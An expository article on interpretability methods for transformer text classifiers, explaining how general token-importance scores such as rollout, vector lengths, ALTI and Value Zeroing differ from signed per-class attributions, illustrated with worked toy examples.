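# Per-class token attributions and general token importance in transformer text classifiers

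## What a text classifier computes and what a token attribution is

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or a social-media post "hate", "offensive" or "normal". Many classifiers are transformers, a type of neural network. They compute one score per class and predict the class with the highest score, without giving a reason. Researchers have therefore developed methods that assign a number to each token (a word or piece of a word) to measure how much it contributed to the output. These numbers, called token attributions, are usually displayed as a heatmap, with stronger colour on tokens that contributed more.

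A heatmap has one number per token, but the network outputs several class scores, and a word can raise one score while lowering another. A token's general importance therefore differs from its effect on a particular class. How a method can compute either quantity depends on how the network turns words into scores.

### From words to class scores

The standard example is BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained it on unlabelled text, mainly by hiding words and having the model predict them. They then trained it further on labelled examples of one task at a time, a step called fine-tuning. Suppose someone has fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and gives it the text "Slow but superb."

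A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer ones break into pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". BERT also puts a classification token (CLS) at the front and a separator token at the end. The review now has six tokens: CLS, "slow", "but", "superb", the full stop and the separator. For tasks with two sentences, the second sentence follows the first separator and ends with its own separator.

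The model then converts each token into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two BERT versions. The embedding is the sum of three learned vectors, which encode the token itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second sentence.

These vectors pass through a stack of encoder layers, twelve in the smaller BERT. The design comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, and every layer repeats the same steps:

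1. **Attention.** For each position the layer computes a set of weights over all positions in the text and outputs the weighted sum of their "value" vectors. In matrix form this is $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where the product of the queries $Q$ and keys $K$ determines the weights, $d_k$ is the length of a key vector, and $V$ holds the values. The smaller BERT does this twelve times in parallel in each layer, in twelve attention heads.
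2. **Residual connection and layer normalization.** The layer adds the input of the attention step back to its output. It then subtracts the mean of the resulting vector, divides by the standard deviation and rescales each entry with learned weights.
3. **Feed-forward network.** A small two-layer network with a non-linear function in the middle transforms each position's vector separately. A second residual connection and a second normalization follow.

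The order varies between models. BERT normalizes after the residual connection, an arrangement that *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls Post-LN.

Attention is the only one of these steps that moves information between token positions. Of the six final vectors, the classifier uses only the one at the CLS position. CLS enters the network with the same embedding for every text, so any information about "superb" in its final vector must have come through the layers' attention steps.

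The output head, the last layers of the classifier, turns this summary vector into scores. (It has nothing to do with the attention heads.) Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, write the head of a BERT classifier as two layers:

$$y = u_{\text{act}}(x_{\text{CLS}} W_{\text{pool}} + b_{\text{pool}})\, W_{\text{cls}} + b_{\text{cls}}$$

The inner part is the pooling layer, a linear map followed by the non-linear function $u_{\text{act}}$, which in BERT is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). The outer part is a linear map with one set of 768 weights for each class. Devlin and colleagues mention only the outer part when they list the parameters that fine-tuning adds. This is consistent with the pooling layer being left over from pre-training, where it was used to predict whether one sentence follows another, according to the *BERT* documentation page from Hugging Face, which maintains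 the software library used in much of this research.

The results $y_1, \dots, y_C$ are the logits, one raw score for each of the $C$ classes. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(y_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp(y_j)}$$

If the logits for "Slow but superb." are −1.0 for negative and 2.0 for positive, the model gives "positive" a probability of about 95%. The softmax denominator includes every class's logit, so one class's probability can rise merely because another class's logit fell. For this reason, the explanation library described in *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) works on logits by default.

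All classes share everything up to and including the pooling layer. They first separate in $W_{\text{cls}}$, where each class has its own weights.

### Classifying with a decoder-only language model

Most chatbots use decoder-only transformers, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A classification token at the front would be useless in these models because it couldn't receive information from the rest of the text. Only the last token can attend to the whole text, so *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) uses that token's final vector as the summary of a clinical note.

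One of the two common choices for the head is a new linear layer. *Selective Fine-Tuning of GPT Architectures for Parameter-Efficient Clinical Text Classification* (2026) computes $z = W_c h_T + b_c$, where $h_T$ is the vector of the last token that is not padding, and then applies softmax, as BERT does. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) likewise turns LLAMA 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, into a classifier by fine-tuning. For multiple-choice questions, *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) uses a variant whose head has a single output. The model runs once for each candidate answer and produces one score per run, so the scores being compared come from different input texts. This head adds only 1,024 parameters to a model with vectors of length 1,024.

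The other choice is to reuse the language model's output layer, a large matrix $E$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product $E h$ gives one logit for each possible next token (*FlashHead*, 2026). To classify a text, one lists the classes in the prompt as options, each with a one-character label, and looks up the logits of those characters at the final position. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark of classification without task-specific training, does this and applies softmax over only those logits. The rows of $E$ for the option characters then serve as $W_{\text{cls}}$.

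### Four datasets

Modarressi and colleagues tested their method on four datasets that are common in research on token attribution. The training-set sizes for the first three come from *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language-understanding tasks.

- **SST-2** has sentences from film reviews, with the classes positive and negative (67,000 training examples).
- **MNLI** has pairs of sentences. The first may entail the second, contradict it or do neither, which gives the classes entailment, contradiction and neutral (393,000).
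- **QNLI** pairs a question with a sentence, and the classifier decides whether the sentence contains the answer (105,000).
- **HateXplain** has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, with the classes hate, offensive and normal.

Unlike the others, HateXplain (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) also records which words people based their judgement on. Three annotators labelled each post and, for hateful and offensive posts, highlighted the parts that justified the label. They highlighted between five and six tokens on average, in posts that average about 23. The labels are noisy. In 919 cases the three annotators chose three different classes, and Mathew and colleagues left those posts out of their analysis. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a model that disagreed with the given label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers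 reviewed these disagreements and found 335 in which the label looked doubtful. They did not review the posts where the model agreed with the label, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many labels are doubtful in the whole dataset, but low accuracy on HateXplain may partly reflect its labels.

### Token attribution, baseline and completeness

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for a function $F$ that represents the network. An attribution for an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, relative to a second input $x'$, is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. For instance, an attribution of 2.4 to "superb" means the word accounts for 2.4 points of whatever score $F$ computes.

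A classifier has $C$ outputs but $F$ has only one, so whoever applies the definition must first pick a class. In their image-recognition example, Sundararajan and colleagues pick the class with the highest score. This is a sensible default, but a different class would generally give different attributions.

The comparison input $x'$, called the baseline, represents absence. It is needed because saying that a word contributed something means comparing the actual output with what the output would have been without the word. For images, a common baseline is an all-black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing the embeddings with vectors of zeros. They acknowledge that no actual text has such embeddings, but argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

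They also advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) makes this part of its definition of a baseline. Class probabilities cannot meet this requirement for every class at once, because they add up to one on any input, including the baseline. In a two-class task, a neutral baseline therefore gives each class a probability of 50%, and attributions of a class's probability account for its difference from that value.

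Completeness is the property that the attributions add up to the thing they are meant to explain. If the positive logit is 2.0 for the review and 0.2 for the baseline, complete attributions for that logit sum to 1.8. Modarressi and colleagues use a version without a baseline input, in which the attributions for a class sum to the logit itself:

$$y_c = \sum_{k=1}^{N} y_{c \leftarrow k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $y_{c \leftarrow k}$ is the share of token $k$ in the score of class $c$. Completeness constrains only the sum of the shares, so a method that assigned the whole 2.0 to the full stop would satisfy the equation. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check, and they need further conditions to single out their own method.

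The subscripts $c$ and $k$ together describe a table with $N$ rows and $C$ columns. For the six tokens of the review and its two classes it might look like this (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| Token | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| slow | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| but | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| superb | −1.8 | +2.4 |
| full stop | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| separator | +0.1 | +0.1 |
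| **Logit** | **−1.0** | **+2.0** |

An ordinary heatmap of the same review shows only six numbers, one per token. These may be one column of the table, normally the one for the predicted class, or general importance scores, which belong to no column. The difference in size grows with the number of classes. For a 23-token HateXplain post, with three possible classes, the table has 69 entries and the heatmap has 23. Poché and colleagues show a classifier with six emotion classes, and their library can display the attributions for all six side by side or for the predicted class alone.

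### Faithfulness

The numbers in such a table may be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a heatmap that highlights "superb" is plausible but unfaithful if the classifier relied on the full stop.

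Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every heatmap misstates what the model did. They conclude that neither human approval nor user performance is evidence of faithfulness. The highlighted words in HateXplain likewise can only test plausibility, because they record why people chose a label.

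One can test the heatmap as a claim about the model. If the prediction depended on "superb", erasing that word should change the output, and erasing a token with a low score should change little. Most experiments on these methods rest on this idea, often using a measure called AOPC, the average fall in the predicted class's probability after the top-ranked tokens are removed. The test assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg spell out without endorsing. It is doubtful even for "Slow but superb.", where "but" does little except affect how the reader weighs the other two words.

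They also argue that it is more useful to establish how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, than to label it faithful or unfaithful. Any heatmap reduces a long computation to a few numbers and will be wrong on some inputs, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample.

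## General importance and per-class effect are two different quantities

To test a heatmap as a claim about the model, one first has to know what its numbers measure. There are two candidates.

The **general importance score** of token $k$ is a single number $s_k \ge 0$, defined without reference to any class. A larger number means the token played a larger part in the computation. The **per-class attribution** $y_{c \leftarrow k}$ is defined for each pair of a token $k$ and a class $c$. It is positive if the token raises that class's score, negative if the token lowers it, and zero if the token does not change it.

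The definition of $s_k$ doesn't specify what "a larger part" means, and methods define it differently. Modarressi and colleagues use the length of a contribution vector, which is the part of an internal vector that a decomposition assigns to one input token. A small example with such vectors shows how much the two quantities can differ.

### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Take a text of three tokens, A, B and C, and a classifier whose summary vector at the CLS position has two entries instead of 768. Suppose a decomposition has already split that vector among the tokens (and CLS itself contributes nothing):

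$$v_A = (2, 0), \qquad v_B = (0, 2), \qquad v_C = (-1, 0)$$

The summary vector is their sum, $x = (1, 2)$. The output head is a single linear map without a bias term. It has one set of weights for each of three classes:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = (0, 1), \qquad w_3 = (-1, 0)$$

Each class's logit is the dot product of the summary vector and that class's weights, so the logits are 1, 2 and −1. The classifier predicts class 2, with a softmax probability of about 71%.

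The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Each logit therefore splits exactly into one share per token, $y_{c \leftarrow k} = v_k \cdot w_c$:

| Token | Contribution vector | Length | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| C | (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Sum** | **(1, 2)** | | **1** | **2** | **−1** |

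A and B tie for first place in length, yet B accounts for the whole of the winning logit and A for none of it. Subtracting A's vector from the summary vector leaves (−1, 2), with logits −1, 2 and 1. Class 2 still has a logit of 2, and even its probability stays at 71%, because classes 1 and 3 have merely swapped scores. Subtracting B's vector instead gives logits of 1, 0 and −1, and class 1 wins. (Deleting the tokens from the text would be a different operation, since a real encoder would then recompute every vector.)

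Token C also has zero attribution for the winning class, but it lowers the score of class 1, the runner-up. That matters when comparing classes, which is a separate question.

The tie between A and B comes from what a length leaves out. A dot product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$y_{c \leftarrow k} = \lVert v_k \rVert \, \lVert w_c \rVert \cos\theta_{k,c}$$

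The length score uses only the first of the three factors. A's vector has a length of 2, and its effect is +2 on class 1, because it points along that class's weights, −2 on class 3, because it points directly away from them, and 0 on class 2, because it is at right angles to them.

With a linear head, a token whose contribution vector is close to zero can have little effect for or against any class, unless the head's weights are very large. This is because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the token's share in a class score cannot exceed, in absolute value, the product of the lengths of its contribution vector and the class's weight vector. A long contribution vector does not guarantee a large effect on any class.

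The table can also be turned into general scores. Summing the absolute values in each row gives 4 for A, 2 for B and 2 for C, while taking the largest absolute value in each row gives 2, 2 and 1. Only the sum ranks A above B, but neither rule is wrong, because "overall effect on the class scores" has no single meaning. Abbasi and colleagues suggest combining the attributions for all classes as future work.

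A token's per-class effect cannot be computed from the lengths and the logits alone. If A and B exchanged vectors, the lengths, the summary vector and the logits would all stay the same, but A would now account for the whole winning logit.

### "Or bolted"

Modarressi and colleagues found something like token A in a real classifier. One of their examples from MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, contains the words "or bolted", and the predicted class is entailment. The two words rank high by vector length, but when the decomposition continues through the output head and gives each class a separate score, they matter for contradiction, not for entailment. A reader who saw only the heatmap of vector lengths would naturally take them to be among the main reasons for the prediction.

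The paper uses this single example as an illustration, so it can't show how often the two rankings diverge. Both rankings also start from the same contribution vectors, so an error in those would affect both. Beyond the arithmetic, the example shows that the rankings do diverge in a trained model on ordinary text, with words that a general heatmap would have highlighted.

### Referring to a class and having a sign

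A per-class attribution differs from a general importance score in that it refers to a class and has a sign. A method can produce scores with only one of these properties.

| | No class chosen | Computed for a chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsigned** | Rollout; length of a contribution vector | Length of a class gradient; attention computed separately for each label |
| **Signed** | Projection of a contribution vector on the whole CLS vector | Complete per-class table |

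Rollout multiplies the layers' token-to-token attention weights into one overall weight per token. Attention weights come out of a softmax and are never negative, so the overall weight can't be negative either. It also isn't specific to any class, because no class enters the calculation. Newer methods can have the same limitation. ExpNet, the method in *Learning to Explain* (2026), is a small neural network that takes BERT's attention patterns around the CLS token and outputs one importance score per token, rather than one per class. It learns from the words that people marked as reasons for a label, while BERT's own weights stay frozen.

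The length of the input word embedding is an even simpler score of this type, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the text. Abbasi and colleagues use it as part of their method because longer embeddings tend to belong to rarer and more informative words.

Some token scores are computed for a chosen class but have no sign. A gradient measures how much a class score would change if an input number changed slightly. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) defines a token's relevance with respect to "our class of interest" and computes this derivative for every entry of the token's embedding. In the smaller BERT, that makes 768 derivatives per token, some positive and some negative. To get one number per token, people usually take the length of the gradient, which is never negative. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) also fixes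 the class, using the correct label, and reports absolute scores. A high score means that the class is sensitive to the token, but it doesn't show whether the token raised or lowered the class score.

Combining the attributions of a token's embedding entries into one score can also remove the sign from a method that had one. Abbasi and colleagues compare their method with several gradient methods, including integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues derived from their axioms. For each token, Abbasi and colleagues add up the absolute values of the entries' attributions. If a token's embedding had two entries with attributions of +3 and −3, the plain sum would be 0, but this rule would give 6. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness only under the plain sum, so this version loses that property too.

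Attention weights can also be specific to a class. *Model Explainability*, InseeFrLab's tutorial for the Python library torchTextClassifiers, describes "label attention", an option that must be enabled before training. With it, the classifier builds a separate summary vector for each class, using separate attention weights over the tokens. This gives one weight for each pair of token and class, as in a per-class table, but the weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a token counts for or against the class. In "This product is not good", a sentence from the tutorial, the classifier might give "not" a large weight in the summary vector for "positive" because the word counts against that class.

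**Signed scores with no class** are less familiar, but the toy classifier provides an example. Projecting each contribution vector onto the direction of the whole summary vector, $v_k \cdot x / \lVert x \rVert$, gives about 0.89 for A, 1.79 for B and −0.45 for C. These scores have a kind of completeness, since they add up to 2.24, the length of $x$, apart from rounding. C's score is negative because its vector partly cancels the others, but C's effect on the class scores varies. It lowers class 1, raises class 3 and leaves class 2 unchanged. A has a positive score even though it adds nothing to the winning class. The formula doesn't include the head's weights, so a different head would leave every projection unchanged.

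Some scores are **signed and computed for a chosen class**. The nine class entries in the toy table are of this kind, and so is the table that Modarressi and colleagues compute for real classifiers. Both are also complete, meaning that each column adds up to its logit, but signed class scores don't have to be complete. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) computes signed scores for a target class, but its formula doesn't guarantee that they add up to the class score. The method compares a token's internal vectors with those from a reference text that has a low score for the target class. It multiplies the differences by the gradient of the class score, weights them by attention and adds up the results over the layers.

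### What a sign changes in practice

Abbasi and colleagues illustrate their method with the sentence "A great movie with poor performers". The method applies the output head to each token's final vector, takes the logit for one class and multiplies it by the norm of the token's input embedding, so each class has its own set of scores. The six words in the example receive +29, +25, +3, +2, −28 and −18.

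Without the signs, four words stand out, with values of 29, 28, 25 and 18. These values show which words have strong effects, but not that the words push the classification in opposite directions, which is the main thing to know about a mixed review.

The sign also affects which tokens count as most important. Abbasi and colleagues treat the tokens with the highest logits for the predicted class as the most important. In this signed ranking, the word at −28 comes last, behind the two words at +2 and +3, although its score has the second-largest absolute value in the sentence. This order is right for finding evidence in favour of a class, but sorting by absolute value is better for finding every word that strongly influences the class score.

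Signs can also be lost when attributions are prepared for display. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (2022) defines a token's importance as an attention weight multiplied by the gradient of the model's decision function with respect to that weight, which can be negative. To make the values easier to display, the paper subtracts the smallest value from every value and rescales the results to add up to one. This would turn the class 1 column of the toy table from +2, 0 and −1 into 75%, 25% and 0%. Token B would get a quarter of the total even though it has no effect on class 1, and token C would look irrelevant even though it lowers the class 1 score.

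The DecompX demo on Hugging Face keeps the signs. It prints the text once for each class, with tokens that have positive scores in green and those with negative scores in red, but it scales each row by that row's largest absolute value. In the invented table for "Slow but superb.", "superb" had −1.8 for the negative class and +2.4 for the positive class. The demo would give both scores the deepest shade in their rows, so a reader can compare tokens within a class but not the strength of one token across classes.

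### The word "importance" does not settle which quantity a paper means

Abbasi and colleagues note that they use "attribution" and "importance" interchangeably. *More Than Words* (2021) starts from a classifier with one score per class, but defines token attribution as a single list of importance scores for the predicted class. Although these are called importance scores, they are one column of a per-class table.

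The InseeFrLab tutorial can cause the same confusion because it recommends Captum, a library for gradient-based attribution, to users who want "a single overall attribution score per token". Yet it explains that positive values support the predicted class and negative values oppose it, so these scores measure per-class effect rather than general importance. The output also has a separate dimension for the top-ranked classes, so a token can have a different score for each class.

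Classifying a method by what it does is safer than relying on what its paper calls the result. A method is class-conditional if choosing another class can change its scores, and signed if its scores can be negative and the sign has meaning. Chefer (2021) shows two heatmaps in its text examples for class-conditional methods, one for the true class and one for the alternative, while a method that takes no class as input produces only one.

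### When general importance is the right question

Some questions about a transformer do not involve a class. An encoder has no classes before fine-tuning. In a finished classifier, the output head takes only the final CLS vector, so the vectors at other positions and in earlier layers have no class scores of their own, but one may still want to know which tokens contributed to them.

The DecompX demo computes both quantities in a single run. For the class scores, it produces a table of tokens by classes, which would have 12 entries for the six tokens of "Slow but superb." and two classes. For the encoder, it produces a length for every pair of tokens in each of the twelve layers, or 432 numbers. Finding out whether the vector at "superb" has absorbed information from "but" by the fifth layer requires one of these 432 numbers. A method that doesn't use the output head has no disadvantage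 here. Because its scores don't depend on the head, they also make it easier to compare encoders that serve different tasks.

Researchers call this blending of information between positions "context mixing." Value Zeroing, one of the methods Abbasi and colleagues use for comparison, measures it by setting a token's value vector to zero in the attention step, which doesn't require a class.

The two questions can arise for the same sentence. Abbasi and colleagues use grammatical test sentences such as "The pedestrian has forgotten Grace", where the singular subject requires "has" and rules out "have". A non-negative number can show whether the vector at the verb's position draws on "pedestrian", which is a question about mixing. One can also hide the verb and ask whether "pedestrian" raises the model's score for "has". Abbasi and colleagues treat this task as classification, with every word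 in the vocabulary as a class. Answering this second question requires a signed number for "has", because the verb's position could draw heavily on "pedestrian" while the model still favoured "have".

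## Importance scores computed without the output head, and what they cannot recover

Several methods measure how strongly one position in an encoder draws on another, and people often use the results to explain a classifier's predictions. Most of these methods account for some part of the encoder that an earlier one left out, but none includes the output head.

### From attention weights to rollout

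The simplest score is the attention weight from the CLS position to each token in the last layer, averaged over the attention heads. In each head, the weight multiplies the token's value vector. A heatmap of the weights omits that vector and therefore its direction.

Attention weights also refer to positions rather than words. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "slow" contains information from "superb", so later attention to that position is partly attention to "superb". *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) tested raw attention weights on sentences in which one known word decides the grammatical form of another. The weights picked out the deciding word less well than random scores did.

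Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced rollout to trace attention back to the input words. They average each layer's attention weights over its heads, which gives a matrix $W$ whose rows show how much each position draws on every other. To represent the residual connection, they add the identity matrix $I$ and halve the result so that each row still sums to one:

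$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives the overall weights, and the CLS row has one number per input token.

Take a two-layer encoder with just three positions: CLS, "slow" and "superb". Suppose that in the first layer every position gives them attention weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and that in the second layer CLS gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. After the adjustment for the residual connection, the first layer's matrix and the second layer's CLS row are:

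$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a_2 = (0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1)$$

Their product is $a_2 A_1 = (0.40,\ 0.25,\ 0.35)$. The last layer's raw attention to "slow" is three times its attention to "superb", but rollout gives "superb" the higher score. The 0.35 for "superb" is the sum of three routes through the first layer: 0.6 × 0.3 via CLS, 0.3 × 0.3 via "slow" and 0.1 × 0.8 via its own position.

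This calculation still leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward network. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information on, not of how the model's internal vectors change. The models in that paper predict a single number, so there are no classes to confuse, but a rollout weight still can't show whether an input raised or lowered the prediction.

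Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a sentence's missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" symbol and measured the effect on the correct class's probability. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout improved little on raw attention in a sentiment classifier, a small variant of BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, where the correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

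In one of their examples, rollout works well but does not distinguish tokens that support the predicted class from tokens that oppose it. The input is "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands for a proper noun, and the model correctly predicts a singular verb. Changing "article" to "articles" flips the prediction. Rollout gives high weights to both "article" and "systems", although a plural noun, if it has any effect here, would be expected to favour the wrong answer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes the same limitation for image classifiers, that rollout estimates what reaches the CLS position regardless of which class has the highest logit.

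### Lengths of vectors

The missing value vectors are the starting point for Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They write the output of an attention head at position $i$ as a sum with one term per token:

$$y_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j)$$

Their score is the length $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$, where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the token's value vector after the layer's output projection. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 gets 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 gets 0.5.

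BERT has many cases like this. In 992 sequences from Wikipedia, the separator token received large attention weights but had short vectors, and its weights and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69. High attention to the separator therefore moves little information. Rarer words also tend to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank), whereas attention weights are almost unrelated to frequency (0.06).

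The term $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$ still has a direction. The score loses it in the last step, because $f(x_j)$ and $-f(x_j)$ have the same length.

A year later, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added the residual connection and the layer normalization that follow attention. The residual connection is simple, because a position's old vector just joins that position's contribution to itself. Layer normalization looks harder, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all tokens at once. Once the model has run, however, that standard deviation is a known number, and every token's part can be divided by it:

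$$g(z_{i \leftarrow j}) = \frac{z_{i \leftarrow j} - m(z_{i \leftarrow j})}{s(z_i)} \odot \gamma$$

In this formula, $z_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the part of the vector $z_i$ that comes from token $j$, $m$ is the mean of a vector's entries, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ is the vector of learned weights, applied entry by entry. The parts add up to the normalized vector, apart from a learned bias. Including these steps showed that attention mixes tokens less than researchers had assumed. Each position mostly keeps its own content, so rollout's even split between attention and the residual connection is a poor approximation.

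*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022), the predecessor of DecompX, extends the decomposition to the end of the encoder layer. It includes the second residual connection and the second normalization but leaves out the feed-forward network's own output, because the network's non-linear function doesn't split into one part per token. GlobEnc puts the lengths of the tokens' parts in each layer into a matrix and multiplies the matrices as rollout does. It doesn't need rollout's fixed identity matrix, because the lengths already include the residual connection.

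On SST-2, scores with the residual connection alone had a rank correlation of 0.73 with a gradient-based score. Adding only the first normalization lowered the correlation to −0.21, and adding the second raised it to 0.77. The learned weights of the two normalizations contain outliers that counteract each other, which may be why including only one distorts the scores. But the gradient-based score is also a length, so a high correlation with it provides no evidence about signs.

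The CLS row of the final matrix estimates each token's contribution to the vector that the output head uses to compute the decision. Modarressi and colleagues describe it, less exactly, as each token's contribution to the model's final decision.

Combining lengths with rollout also loses direction in every layer, instead of once at the end. Suppose a token contributes (1, 0) to the CLS vector through one intermediate position and (−1, 0) through another. Its total contribution is zero, but summing the lengths gives 2. Modarressi and colleagues call rollout the most important weakness of these earlier methods, so their method, DecompX, passes whole vectors from layer to layer.

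### Distances instead of lengths

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, give two reasons for distrusting vector lengths. First, the parts of a vector point in quite different directions, so a long part may do little to determine the whole vector. Second, a few entries in transformer vectors are disproportionately large and dominate the Euclidean length, which squares each entry.

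Their method, ALTI, measures how close each token's part $T_i(x_j)$ is to the attention block's whole output $y_i$. It uses the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries:

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\right)}$$

For example, the toy classifier's contribution vectors, (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 0), can serve as the parts and their sum, (1, 2), as the output. The output has an L1 length of 3, and tokens A, B and C lie at distances of 3, 1 and 4 from it. Subtracting each distance from 3 gives 0, 2 and −1. Clipping turns C's −1 into 0, and normalization then gives scores of 0, 1 and 0.

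ALTI uses direction, but only relative to the encoder's own output. Clipping then removes the remaining sign, and rollout combines the layers. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the second layer normalization, which had mattered greatly for GlobEnc, had a negligible effect. They acknowledge that the method does not consider the classifier on top of the encoder, and so doesn't explain each output class.

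*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes Value Zeroing, which includes the feed-forward network by rerunning the layer. To measure how much position $i$ draws on token $j$, it sets the token's value vector to zero in all the layer's attention heads and recomputes the output at position $i$. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights don't change. Deleting the token's vector from the layer's input would also change the attention weights.

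The score is the cosine distance between the old and new outputs, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Subtracting each token's vector from the toy summary vector and applying the same measure gives 0.40 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.05 for C. A gets a substantial score because removing it turns the summary vector a long way, although the winning logit stays at 2. Value Zeroing loses the sign at this step because cosine distance measures how far the vector turned but not in which direction.

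### A score learned from human highlights

ExpNet, the method in *Learning to Explain*, learns to score tokens instead of using a hand-made formula. For each token, it takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, one from CLS to the token and one from the token to CLS in each of the twelve heads. A network with one hidden layer of 16 units and only 417 parameters turns these weights into a score between 0 and 1.

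This network takes attention weights as input, and its training target is 1 if a word was highlighted as a reason for the label and 0 otherwise. Neither the inputs nor the targets indicate which class a word supports, so "superb" in a positive review and "dull" in a negative one would both have a target of 1.

People produced the training highlights for HateXplain. A language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) produced those for SST-2 and CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable, but people annotated the test sentences. ExpNet learned from two of the three tasks at a time and was scored on the third by F1, which combines the share of highlighted tokens it found with the share of its choices that were right. It scored 0.473 on HateXplain, against 0.356 for rollout, and 0.398 on SST-2, against 0.133 for rollout. On CoLA it scored 0.468. Marking tokens at random scored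 0.387 there, higher than any of the twelve existing methods in the comparison.

These figures measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The output head affects ExpNet's training indirectly, because the training set includes only texts that BERT classified correctly. After training, ExpNet's scores for a text depend only on the encoder's attention weights.

### Replacing the output head

Better analysis of the encoder cannot turn any of these scores into per-class attributions. The argument has four steps:

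1. The score $s_k$ of token $k$ depends only on the text and the encoder (and, for ExpNet, on a small network that is already trained).
2. Keep the encoder and multiply every weight of a linear output head without a bias by −1. The token's share in the score of class $c$ changes from $v_k \cdot w_c$ to $-v_k \cdot w_c$, so every non-zero per-class attribution changes sign.
3. By the first step, $s_k$ stays the same.
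4. No rule can therefore work out the signs from the scores. It would receive identical numbers for both classifiers and would have to give opposite answers.

We also can't recover the class from the scores. Swapping two classes' weights swaps their attributions but, like negating all the weights, leaves $s_k$ unchanged.

The table shows both changes applied to the toy classifier. The last three columns list the attributions for classes 1, 2 and 3.

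| Token | Length | ALTI-style score | Cosine distance | Original head | Negated head | Classes 1 and 2 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.40 | +2, 0, −2 | −2, 0, +2 | 0, +2, −2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0, +2, 0 | 0, −2, 0 | +2, 0, 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −1, 0, +1 | +1, 0, −1 | 0, −1, +1 |
| **Logits** | | | | **1, 2, −1** | **−1, −2, 1** | **2, 1, −1** |

The predicted class is 2 with the original head, 3 with the negated head and 1 after the swap. All three classifiers have the same importance scores.

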